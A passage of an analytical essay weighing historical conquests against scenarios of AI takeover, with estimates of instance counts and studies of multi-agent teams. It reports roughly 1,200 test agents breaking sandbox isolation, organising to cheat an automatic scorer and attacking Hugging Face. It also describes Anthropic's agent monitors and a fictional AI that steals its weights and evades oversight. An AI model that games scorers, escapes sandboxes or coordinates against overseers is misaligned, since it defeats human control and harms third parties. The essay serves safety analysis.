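| Rēkohu, 1835 | Ship and muskets | 900 against about 1,800 | None | Little | None | Never | Displacement |
| India, 1757–1818 | Small | 3,000 against 50,000 at Plassey | Nobles, bankers, sepoys | Little | The sea, then Bengal | A few decades | Rule |
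| Sudan, 1896–98 | Very large | 25,800 against 35,000 to 50,000 | Egyptian and Sudanese troops | Little | Egypt | Not in 13 years | Rule |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1895–96 | Small | 17,700 against 100,000 | Eritrean troops | Little | Eritrea and Italy | 28 years, before the invasion | Failure |
| Western powers in Japan, from 1853 | Large at first | Four ships at first | Few | Little | America and Europe | About 50 years | Limited control |

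### Allies, a safe base and a divided enemy

Invaders came to rule large populations in Mexico, Peru, India and Sudan. In all four places, local people fought for the invaders, and the defenders could not reach the base that supplied the invasion. The defenders were also divided by a civil war, an old rivalry with a neighbor or a general's secret deal. The technology gap varied much more. It was very large in Sudan and small in India, and a large gap was not enough for Spain to conquer southern Chile.

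Spain in Chile and Italy in Ethiopia also had local troops and a safe base, but neither had a local ally who could make the rest of the country obey. No Mapuche leader had that authority, and the Ethiopian lords who might have worked with Italy mostly joined Menelik. But the Mapuche and the Ethiopians also had decades to acquire horses or rifles, which would explain equally well why Spain and Italy failed.

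The invaders of Rēkohu had no local allies, but they did not need any to overpower fewer than 2,000 people who would not fight. Governing millions is harder, because it takes more soldiers, tax collectors and interpreters than a small force can bring.

Copying ended the lead of Ngāpuhi but not that of the East India Company, which had its finances to fall back on.

Ten contests are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Anyone filling in the table also already knows who won, which can bias how they judge the conditions. Most of the contests are famous, and people tend to remember successful conquests, so the table probably overrepresents them.

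### Kokotajlo's conquerors and the ones who failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso. He thinks three such conquerors from the same small region within a few decades cannot be a coincidence, though he grants that history is full of spectacular conquerors, such as Alexander the Great, who may have been very good or very lucky. He adds that these were not a few successes among many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean in which the Portuguese could succeed or fail. He had not heard of Afonso on the morning he began writing, but found him after predicting from the other two cases that similar stories would exist from around that time.

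The prediction deserves some credit, since it could have failed. The cluster is also good evidence that Spain and Portugal shared some advantage. But Kokotajlo was looking for another success, so his search wouldn't turn up failures. The cases are not fully independent either, because Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

Failures are easy to find. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with a royal licence to conquer it and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico alive eight years later. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca and had seen what capturing a ruler could achieve. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, took one chief after another hostage, and died by the Mississippi in 1542 without conquering anything. About half his men survived. Valdivia was killed in Chile, and Afonso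 failed to capture Aden.

The conquistadors beat the two largest empires in the Americas but often failed against peoples with smaller governments. A conqueror could take over an empire's tribute, storehouses and subjects used to obeying a distant ruler, whereas the chiefdoms of Florida had much less to seize.

Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests happen *occasionally*, and three real examples are enough to support that, however he chose them. They can't show how often such attempts succeed, because estimating that requires starting with a list of attempts, including the failures.

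### How often the stronger side wins

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) counts defeats as well as victories. It covers wars between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War database, in which one side was much stronger. Arreguín-Toft measured strength by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces. He halved the result for the stronger side, because powerful states have other commitments, and included the war if the ratio was still at least five to one.

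A five-to-one advantage is less lopsided here than it sounds. The ratio is ten to one before halving, and because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, a country reaches that ratio with about 3.2 times as many of each as its opponent. Even so, the weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and its share of wins rose over time.

Arreguín-Toft explains the upsets by strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, mainly attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared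 with 2.7. He thinks delay favours the weaker side because the public or the elite in the stronger country expects a quick victory and loses patience.

However, the two sides rarely used opposite approaches. They did so in only 22 wars and used the same approach in 151, according to a table from his later book that is reproduced in a reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013). The table's percentages imply that the weaker side won about 35 of the same-approach wars and 14 of the opposite-approach wars. About seven in ten of the weaker sides' victories therefore came in wars that the theory predicts the stronger side should win.

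He also had to reduce each war to one pair of strategies. He describes four pairs in Vietnam, for example, and classifies the war by the one he thinks decided it. Knowing who won can bias that choice. He accepts that his figures can show only a correlation.

Arreguín-Toft's measure of strength does not include weapons, so the study shows that numbers often fail to decide wars but cannot show whether better weapons do. The publisher's description of the book (Arreguín-Toft, 2005) presents the pattern as independent of weapons technology. If that is right, strategy matters among armies with similar equipment, but equipment could matter too.

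In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) criticise him for mixing guerrilla wars with conventional ones and for not controlling for other influences. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, in which rebels fought a government or occupier mainly as guerrillas. They counted a war as a win for the government or occupier if it made no political concessions, a draw if it met some of the rebels' demands, and a loss if it met nearly all of them. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. The win rate for other states fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

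Lyall and Wilson think vehicles are largely to blame for modern armies' worse record against rebels. Nineteenth-century armies got most of their food from the local population, often by force, and in the process learned who lived where and who supported whom. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from abroad and lives on isolated bases. It has fewer infantrymen and knows less about the people around it, so it punishes the wrong people and drives them towards the rebels.

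To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armoured vehicles a year before the war. Among 167 wars since 1918, moving from the least mechanised quarter of armies (more than 833 soldiers per vehicle) to the most mechanised (108 or fewer) cut the army's estimated chance of victory by 50 per cent, with a wide margin of error of 7 to 89 per cent. Outside help for the rebels cut the army's chance by 87 per cent and being a foreign occupier cut it by 59 per cent, while mountains made no clear difference.

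The comparison between armies after 1918 is better evidence than the fall in victories around the First World War, because nationalism and the supply of cheap weapons were also changing while victories fell. But armies with many vehicles may still differ from others in ways the study does not measure. The size of the decline also depends on what counts as winning. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, counted military successes by foreign powers and found 24 in 33 campaigns before 1946 and 16 in 33 later.

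If Lyall and Wilson are right, technology that wins battles can make it harder to govern people. Kitchener's railway brought his guns to Omdurman, but in guerrilla wars of that era, armies that used railways did slightly worse than those that didn't, though this could be chance. The data provide little evidence about the most one-sided conquests, because Lyall and Wilson required at least 100 casualties on each side and, as they acknowledge, probably missed rebels whose whole societies were destroyed. No list of wars includes countries that gave in without fighting, as Japan did in 1854.

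### Equipment and how armies use it

Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004) covers conventional battles but not guerrilla or nuclear war. Biddle, a political scientist, argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that troops who advance in the open die in large numbers. Armies survive by using what he calls the modern system, in which troops take cover, spread out, advance in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover, and hold reserves behind a deep defence. As weapons improve, they do more and more harm to armies that can't do all this, but relatively little extra harm to those that can.

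On this theory, a weapon's value depends on the skill of the people it is aimed at. The theory fits Sudan fairly well, since Kitchener lost more men storming trenches at the Atbara than shooting down charges across open ground at Omdurman. The "gunfighter pā" of the Musket Wars worked similarly.

According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, Biddle tested the theory on three battles that seem to favour explanations based on numbers or technology: the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British attempt to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood in 1944, and the Gulf War of 1991. He then used statistics and computer simulations. Choosing unfavourable cases is a sensible way to learn more from a small number of them, but three battles cannot show how much skill matters on average.

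Biddle thinks numbers or technology can sometimes overwhelm better tactics, as the blog post *Biddle* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2006) points out. In 1991 the American-led coalition's technology would probably have beaten Iraq however either side fought. His evidence also comes from armies with industrial weapons, which the Aztecs lacked. They could have taken cover from Spanish guns, but they still could not have shot through steel armour.

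Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, similarly argues that researchers studying guerrilla war should consider an army's vehicles together with how it uses them. If he is right, Lyall and Wilson's result may partly reflect habits that usually come with vehicles, such as staying on large bases.

### Technology in 1500 and wealth today

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) recorded which technologies, such as steel, paper, ploughs, muskets and ocean-going ships, were in use in 1500, before European colonisation, in what are now 113 countries. They averaged the results within each of five sectors, then across the sectors, to give each country a score from 0 to 1. Where several cultures lived within a country's modern borders, they based the score on the most advanced one.

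Western Europe's average technology score was 0.94, compared with 0.88 for China, 0.70 for India and its neighbours, and 0.14 for the Americas. These scores fit the events of the sixteenth century, when Europeans conquered empires in the Americas but mostly took only ports in Asia. However, we can't tell from this how much of the difference was due to technology and how much to disease. The East India Company also conquered India more than two centuries later, when the gap in weapons was small.

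Technology in 1500 also predicts income today. NYU DRI's *Was the poverty of Africa determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), a summary by Easterly, says that it explains, in the statistical sense, 78 per cent of the income gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Comin and his co-authors warn that this correlation does not prove causation, because good institutions or geography could have helped the same places in both periods. They tried to rule this out by comparing sectors within a country. Sectors ahead of the country's average in one period tended to be ahead in the next, which suggests that having older technology makes newer technology cheaper to adopt.

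Bet On It's *Ancestry and Long-Run Growth Reading Club* notes that a place's technology in 1500 only mildly predicts how rich it is today. The prediction becomes strong if one instead uses the technology of the places that the inhabitants' ancestors came from. The land that is now the United States had little of this technology in 1500, but most Americans descend from people who arrived later. The result therefore partly reflects conquest and migration. People whose ancestors came from technologically advanced places tend to be richer today, including where they displaced others, but the data do not show how they came to control the land.

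A lead could also disappear. In 1000 BC the Middle East scored 0.95 and Western Europe 0.65, and by 1500 their order had reversed.

### Commanders and what they started with

None of these four studies measures the commanders' ability, so evidence about individuals has to come from the cases. The best comparison is between Cortés and Narváez in 1520. Both led Spaniards with the same kinds of weapons, and Cortés defeated a force that Kokotajlo puts at twice the size of his. Cortés was probably the more able commander, although he also had a year's experience of Mexico and the means to pay bribes.

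Cortés's ability therefore probably decided which Spaniard led the conquest. It is less clear that his ability decided whether Spain conquered Mexico, since more ships kept arriving. Even at his weakest, he commanded armed men and had an alliance with Tlaxcala.

Lautaro comes closest to having changed events from a low position. He could use what he learned as a captive of the Spanish only because the Mapuche already had warriors fighting Spain and a custom of choosing leaders in wartime. The Mapuche kept winning after he died.

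The others started with more power. Hongi Hika was already a chief, and his people controlled the best harbour for buying guns. Clive had a company's army and money, and Menelik had a kingdom. Nobody in the ten contests used intelligence alone to go from having no followers to ruling a society.

We do not know how any of these people would have scored on an intelligence test. Lautaro's advantage was partly information, and Cortés's was largely persuasion. Kokotajlo allows that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment might have conquered Mexico under an exceptional commander. But it is hard to recognise an exceptional commander except by results, which depend partly on luck. De Soto had more men and more experience of the Americas than most commanders, and he took risks much like Pizarro's, but he failed.

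## AI systems as single agents and as organised groups

An AI developer can run many copies of the same trained model at once, and each copy, or instance, can work on a separate task. Cortés, by contrast, could not fight in Florida and Mexico at the same time. Because one model can have as many instances as an army has soldiers, it is unclear whether to compare it with a person or with a group.

### One model, many instances

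A model's skills are stored in its parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Copying those numbers copies the skills exactly (in Henrich's equation, both *a* and *b* would be zero), so a skill survives even if there are few copies. But exact copying doesn't improve the skill, because it produces no variation.

Instances of a model share everything it learned in training, but they don't automatically share what they learn afterwards. If one instance spends a day working out how a company keeps its accounts, that knowledge exists only in its context, the text it can refer to while it works. Other instances benefit only if the first one leaves notes they can read, or if the developer uses records of its work to train the model further. Cornwall's mining firms also had to share knowledge in writing, but instances can read much faster than mining engineers.

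Common training also gives instances the same blind spots. Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 60 per cent of the time, no more often than one person would be. Instances of one model fall in between, because their instructions differ and their outputs are partly random.

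Instances with identical parameters can also work against each other, such as by negotiating opposite sides of a contract. A thousand instances with the same instructions and a shared set of notes are more like a very disciplined firm, or one agent that can be in a thousand places. So we can't infer the number of agents from the number of models. Grace argued that an AI would need to be on the scale of a society to match a society's achievements. A single model might reach that scale if there were enough computers to run it and its instances could work together.

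### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a person, a week of waiting for bacteria to grow in a laboratory would seem like 19 years. Bostrom suggests that it might partly avoid this problem by being very small or by operating in a virtual world.

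A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. It is especially good at work that its members can divide up and do in parallel. Adding members or organising them better can improve it.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. This advantage is more than speed, even though a person with enough time and paper could in principle carry out the steps of any computer program. At one operation a second, that person would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word by hand from a model with 100 billion parameters, and would not understand the result.

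Bostrom thinks humans owe their achievements largely to the quality of their brains, and cites isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who accomplish far more than apes without belonging to a huge society. But even a small band inherits a great deal of knowledge, so this example has the same problem as the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. With AI the forms can overlap, since a developer could run many instances of a model that was already fast and clever.

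### Karnofsky and Amodei on numbers

Most stories of AI takeover rely on the AI being more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that numbers might be enough. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer, and no more. He also assumes that training it takes far more computing than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that after training, the developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

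That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He discussed this "AI population explosion" again a year later in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023).

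Karnofsky argues that AI systems held by many companies and governments would not keep one another in check if they coordinated against humans, because then only the total numbers and resources on each side would matter. This is correct if the AIs do coordinate, but that is a large assumption. The Aztecs' subjects and enemies would also have been an overwhelming force against Cortés if they had all been on the same side. Karnofsky states the assumption openly and leaves the question of why AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity to other posts.

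Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, uses a more popular image for the same idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It has millions of geniuses, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

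Amodei's "country of geniuses" combines all three of Bostrom's forms, so Amodei assumes much more than Karnofsky does. He also describes what would slow the geniuses down, including missing data, human rules and experiments that take a fixed time. The word "country" also implies institutions such as markets, courts and managers, which 50 million brilliant people would need to turn their individual efforts into joint results.

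### How many instances could run at once

Amodei's number is plausible as an upper limit. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and manages to use 40 per cent of that capacity. The whole cluster then performs

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and each of these active parameters requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10 tokens a second, or roughly 450 English words a minute, therefore needs

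2 × 10¹¹ × 10 = 2 × 10¹² operations per second.

Dividing the first number by the second gives 40 million instances, about the population of Canada.

The same method gives a smaller number than Karnofsky's several hundred million if we start from the computing used for training. If training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a plausible figure for a large recent model, the same amount of computing would run our example model for about 8 million instance-years, which is still a large workforce. Karnofsky's estimate is for a hypothetical system that needs much more computing to train, relative to what it needs to run.

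Limited memory reduces the number of instances further. A model keeps intermediate results for each earlier token in the chip's memory to avoid reprocessing its whole context for every new token. The amount varies a lot between designs, but suppose it is 100 kilobytes per token, and that each chip has 60 gigabytes left after storing its share of the model. If 40 million instances ran on 200,000 chips, each chip would hold 200 instances, with 0.3 gigabytes for each. That is only enough for a context of 3,000 tokens, or a few pages.

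| Context per instance | Memory per instance | Instances per chip | Total instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 0.3 GB | 200 | 40 million |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 GB | 60 | 12 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 GB | 6 | 1.2 million |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 100 GB | 0.6 | 120,000 |

An instance that has to understand a large program or remember a week of work needs a long context, so the number of useful instances may be nearer one million than 40 million. Long contexts also take more computing per token, which the table doesn't include. Engineers can compress these stored results or move them to cheaper memory while an instance waits, so more instances may be able to run. The developer will probably also want some of its chips for serving customers and training the next model.

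### When more agents do better, and when they do worse

A million instances of an AI model could do a million unrelated jobs, such as answering customers' letters, without coordinating. To work as a group, they would have to divide a task and combine the results. Researchers have tested this ability in AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal.

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its internal test of research questions. But the comparison did not hold the amount of work equal. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, and it found that token use accounted for most of the variation in performance on a similar test.

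*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by keeping tools, instructions and token budgets the same across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different questions separately, teams with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, in which each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. Teams also gained little once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks.

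Bostrom's description of collective superintelligence would predict that pattern. When a task is hard to divide, agents spend much of their budget explaining things to each other, and a mistake by one can spoil the work of the next, as in the O-ring model.

In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua and colleagues gave two AI agents one feature each to add to the same program and let them send each other messages. On average, success rates were about 30 per cent lower than when one agent added both features. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partner was doing.

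Teams can also waste the ability of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu and colleagues put a better-informed agent in a group and told the others which one it was. The groups still did up to 38 per cent worse than the expert alone, because they tended to compromise between its answer and everyone else's. The problem was worse in larger groups.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into the problem of shared blind spots when he had 16 instances of Claude, Anthropic's model, write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). The instances worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. But when they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which is one enormous task, they all found the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of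 the files with an existing compiler, so that each instance could look for errors in a different part. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could compile Linux.

Another Anthropic experiment, published in April 2026, shows how much variety can help. Nine instances of Claude, each given a different starting point, worked on a research problem in AI safety and posted their findings to a common forum. They far surpassed two human researchers who had spent a week on the problem. Without different starting points, the instances soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The experiment doesn't show what one instance could have done with as much computing as all nine, and the group's best method brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on a model it had already released.

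Most of these tests used models that newer ones have surpassed, and a group's weaknesses may disappear as its members get better at explaining themselves. The tests also used small teams, and the number of pairs of agents that might need to talk to each other rises from 45 in a team of ten to about 719,000 in a team of 1,200.

### The 1,200 agents at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of that size organised itself without permission. OpenAI was testing agents on computer security problems, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it apart from the others. Over several days the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the incident, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,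 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, one agent decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board. More than 50 others posted there within a few hours, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the board to help each other cheat on the test. This cooperation led to the attack on Hugging Face, which some 700 of them joined. The aim that appeared most often in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

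The agents had a rough division of labour. One with a larger budget took over the first agent's work and directed much of the research into cheating, and others volunteered to end their own attempts early to get information for what they called the "collective". New techniques spread fast. Within hours of one agent designing a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it, whereas Ngāpuhi's rivals took about ten years to catch up in muskets.

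Nearly all this activity came from instances of one unreleased model, with roughly 5 per cent coming from another. That may have made cooperation easier, since the agents had similar skills and could expect others to reason as they did. They also shared the mistaken belief that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated, and together they put a great deal of effort into solving this nonexistent problem.

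The incident is better evidence that agents can organise in large numbers than that their numbers made them more capable. Nobody ran the same test with ten agents, so we can't tell whether 700 attackers achieved much more than a few would have. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at one week of activity. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how far the security breach went or how well the safeguards worked.

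### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Companies also use large numbers of agents on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes how some of them delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents.

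Anthropic rated its research and engineering work on a six-level scale, from no use of AI to work that AI does entirely without people. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This means it can do most of a task from a brief description while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none is at the top level. These figures are less reliable than an outside measurement, because Anthropic took them from its own records, used its own models to do the rating, and benefits from impressive numbers as a seller of AI.

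People could directly watch only a small share of what so many agents do. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents carried them out and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them.

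Thirty thousand agents is a tiny fraction of the upper limit calculated above, but most companies have fewer employees. Many of the agents may be doing small, unconnected tasks for different researchers, so the number doesn't show that they work as one organisation or measure what they produce together.

### From more code to more software

Evidence from programming suggests that much of the gain individuals get from AI does not carry over to what groups produce. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

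One explanation is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when they speed up part of it. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*),

relative to the original speed. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, *p* would be about 0.36. Coding would then have been only a little over a third of the work of a release, with the rest going into things like deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. This is just an illustration, because 180 per cent is the largest increase the economists found, and more activity is not the same as faster work.

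Redwood Research argues in a post that even if AI writes 90 per cent of the code, engineers may be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code.

Human review has also become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) nonetheless describes a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Agents would then have to do most of the reviewing and coordinating too, and the experiments on teams suggest that they have been weaker at coordinating than at writing code.

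Researchers disagree about how much AI research, which also needs computers for experiments, speeds up when its workers become more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it has observed, which would mean workers around 40 times as productive. The post guesses that making workers 5 times as fast would be enough, and that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at around 8 times. If Anthropic is right, even very large gains in individual productivity would do little to speed up overall progress.

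The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the assessment's main finding is that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He added that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. More computers and staff could also have contributed to the doubling, and outsiders can't easily separate these causes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

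## Which historical conditions hold for advanced AI

The invaders who came to rule large populations had local allies and a base that their opponents could not reach. How far conclusions from history apply to AI depends on whether the same conditions hold and on who, if anyone, would be taking power. AI systems might take it for themselves, against human wishes. A small group of people might take it using AI that obeys them. Firms run mostly by AI might also gradually do so much of the world's work that most people lose their income and influence, without anyone seizing power. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each condition holds for each outcome.

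| Condition | AI systems take power | A human group takes power with AI | Firms displace human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure base | Weak while people own the data centres | Strong for a government, weaker for a company | Strong while the law protects property |
| Control of production | Weak until machines can run factories | Strong for a government | Firms can buy what they need |
| Divided opponents, willing allies | Opponents divided, allies uncertain | Both likely | Customers and investors are willing |
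| Lead that rivals cannot copy in time | Doubtful, unless growth is very fast | Has to last only as long as the seizure | Not needed |
| Common purpose | Unproven | Obedient AI would supply it | Not needed |
| Granted power | Mostly withheld so far | Plotters start with some | Ordinary contracts supply it |

### A base and a supply of machines

Cortés could get men and ships from Cuba and Spain, and the Aztecs could not stop them at the source. AI systems have no such base. They run in data centres that need constant electricity and that their owners can switch off, so an AI that turned against people would start out in its opponents' territory.

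In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story in which an AI called Sable overcomes this problem. As Kraus (2025) summarises it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Sable steals a copy of its own parameters, runs the copy where nobody monitors it, and gains access to biology laboratories. It then starts a pandemic, improves itself, and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus replies that people could make many of these steps harder. Companies could guard the parameters better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could check the memories and messages of more capable ones for signs of a plot.

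A stolen copy also needs chips. If each chip can run six instances with long contexts, 1,000 rented chips could run about 6,000 instances. That is five times as many agents as used the message board at OpenAI, but the AI would have to pay the rent, and the chips' owners could still turn it off. Copies scattered across many countries would be harder to find. They would be a little like the Mapuche, who had no capital for Spain to capture. Being scattered helped the Mapuche stay independent, but it did not help them rule anyone else.

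Production is a bigger obstacle. An AI that gained control of a data centre would be in much the same position as the Aztecs with their captured cannon, because it would depend on people to run power stations and chip factories and replace broken parts. *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy and others, warns that "godlike" AIs could simply take the electric grid if they needed more energy, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). But to keep the grid running, an AI would have to get the engineers to keep working or have robots that could replace them, and the warning largely assumes this without showing it.

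Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would do as badly against a superintelligence as "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The strongest argument for this comparison is that people cannot plan against weapons whose principles they don't know. An officer in 1825 might have prepared for a better musket, but not for a guided missile. He couldn't have explained how a modern military would beat him, so the fact that nobody can explain exactly how an AI would win doesn't refute the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares add that computer chips could let an AI think thousands of times faster than people, and that it would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools.

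However, a modern army gets its firepower from factories, so one modern soldier sent back to 1825 would soon run out of ammunition. The comparison assumes the AI already has an industrial base, but it would first have to build one. Kraus doubts this would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Similarly, in the conquest of Mexico, the Aztecs suffered more from being unable to make Spanish weapons than from not understanding them.

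In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Collier traces the disagreement to an assumption that she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. They expect a single AI to improve its own code so effectively that the amount of computing power it has will hardly matter. If they are right, the AI needs few supplies and the comparison with 1825 is reasonable. If each improvement instead takes more chips and experiments, the AI will depend on people for longer, giving them more chances to notice what it is doing.

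### Growing from 1 per cent

An AI system or AI-run firm could start small and still overtake everyone else if it kept growing faster. Suppose a group produces 1 per cent of the world's output and doubles it every year, while everyone else's output grows by 3 per cent a year. The two are equal after *t* years, when

2^*t* = 99 × 1.03^*t*,

so

*t* = ln 99 / (ln 2 − ln 1.03) ≈ 6.9 years.

Starting with a tenth as much would delay this by only three and a half years. The growth rate matters more. If the group grew by 30 per cent a year instead of doubling, it would need nearly 20 years to catch up.

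Grace asks whether there is any theoretical reason to expect intelligence to win out over a head start in money, allies and rights. There is one if intelligence lets its owner grow faster, the faster growth continues, and the owner can keep the proceeds. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk similarly argues that the richest people got so rich because they were good enough to stay at the top of an enterprise that could grow to the size of the world market, not because they were a million times as clever or hard-working as the average person. The commenter suggests that conquest may work the same way when each victory helps with the next. Beyond some threshold, how far a conqueror gets would then depend more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of the original advantage.

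Doubling every year is an extreme assumption, since even China's economy took about seven years to double when it was growing fastest. The group would also be conspicuous long before it caught up, with about 7 per cent of world output after three years and 22 per cent after five. During that time everyone else together would have a much larger economy and could tax the group, regulate it, refuse to sell it chips, or copy it.

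### Rivals four months behind

Copying may be the most important of these responses, because it ended Ngāpuhi's advantage in muskets within about ten years. AI has been spreading much faster. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

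Other measurements suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public tests may understate the gap by almost half. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth.

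Now suppose that the fast-growing group has a rival that follows exactly the same path four months later. When the leader's output is 2^*t*, the rival's is 2^(*t* − 1/3), because four months is a third of a year. The leader is always ahead by a factor of

2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

With two such rivals, the leader would have only 39 per cent of the three groups' combined output. Its output would still double every year, but its share would not grow.

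The result depends on how fast everyone is growing, because the same delay produces a larger lead in output when growth is faster.

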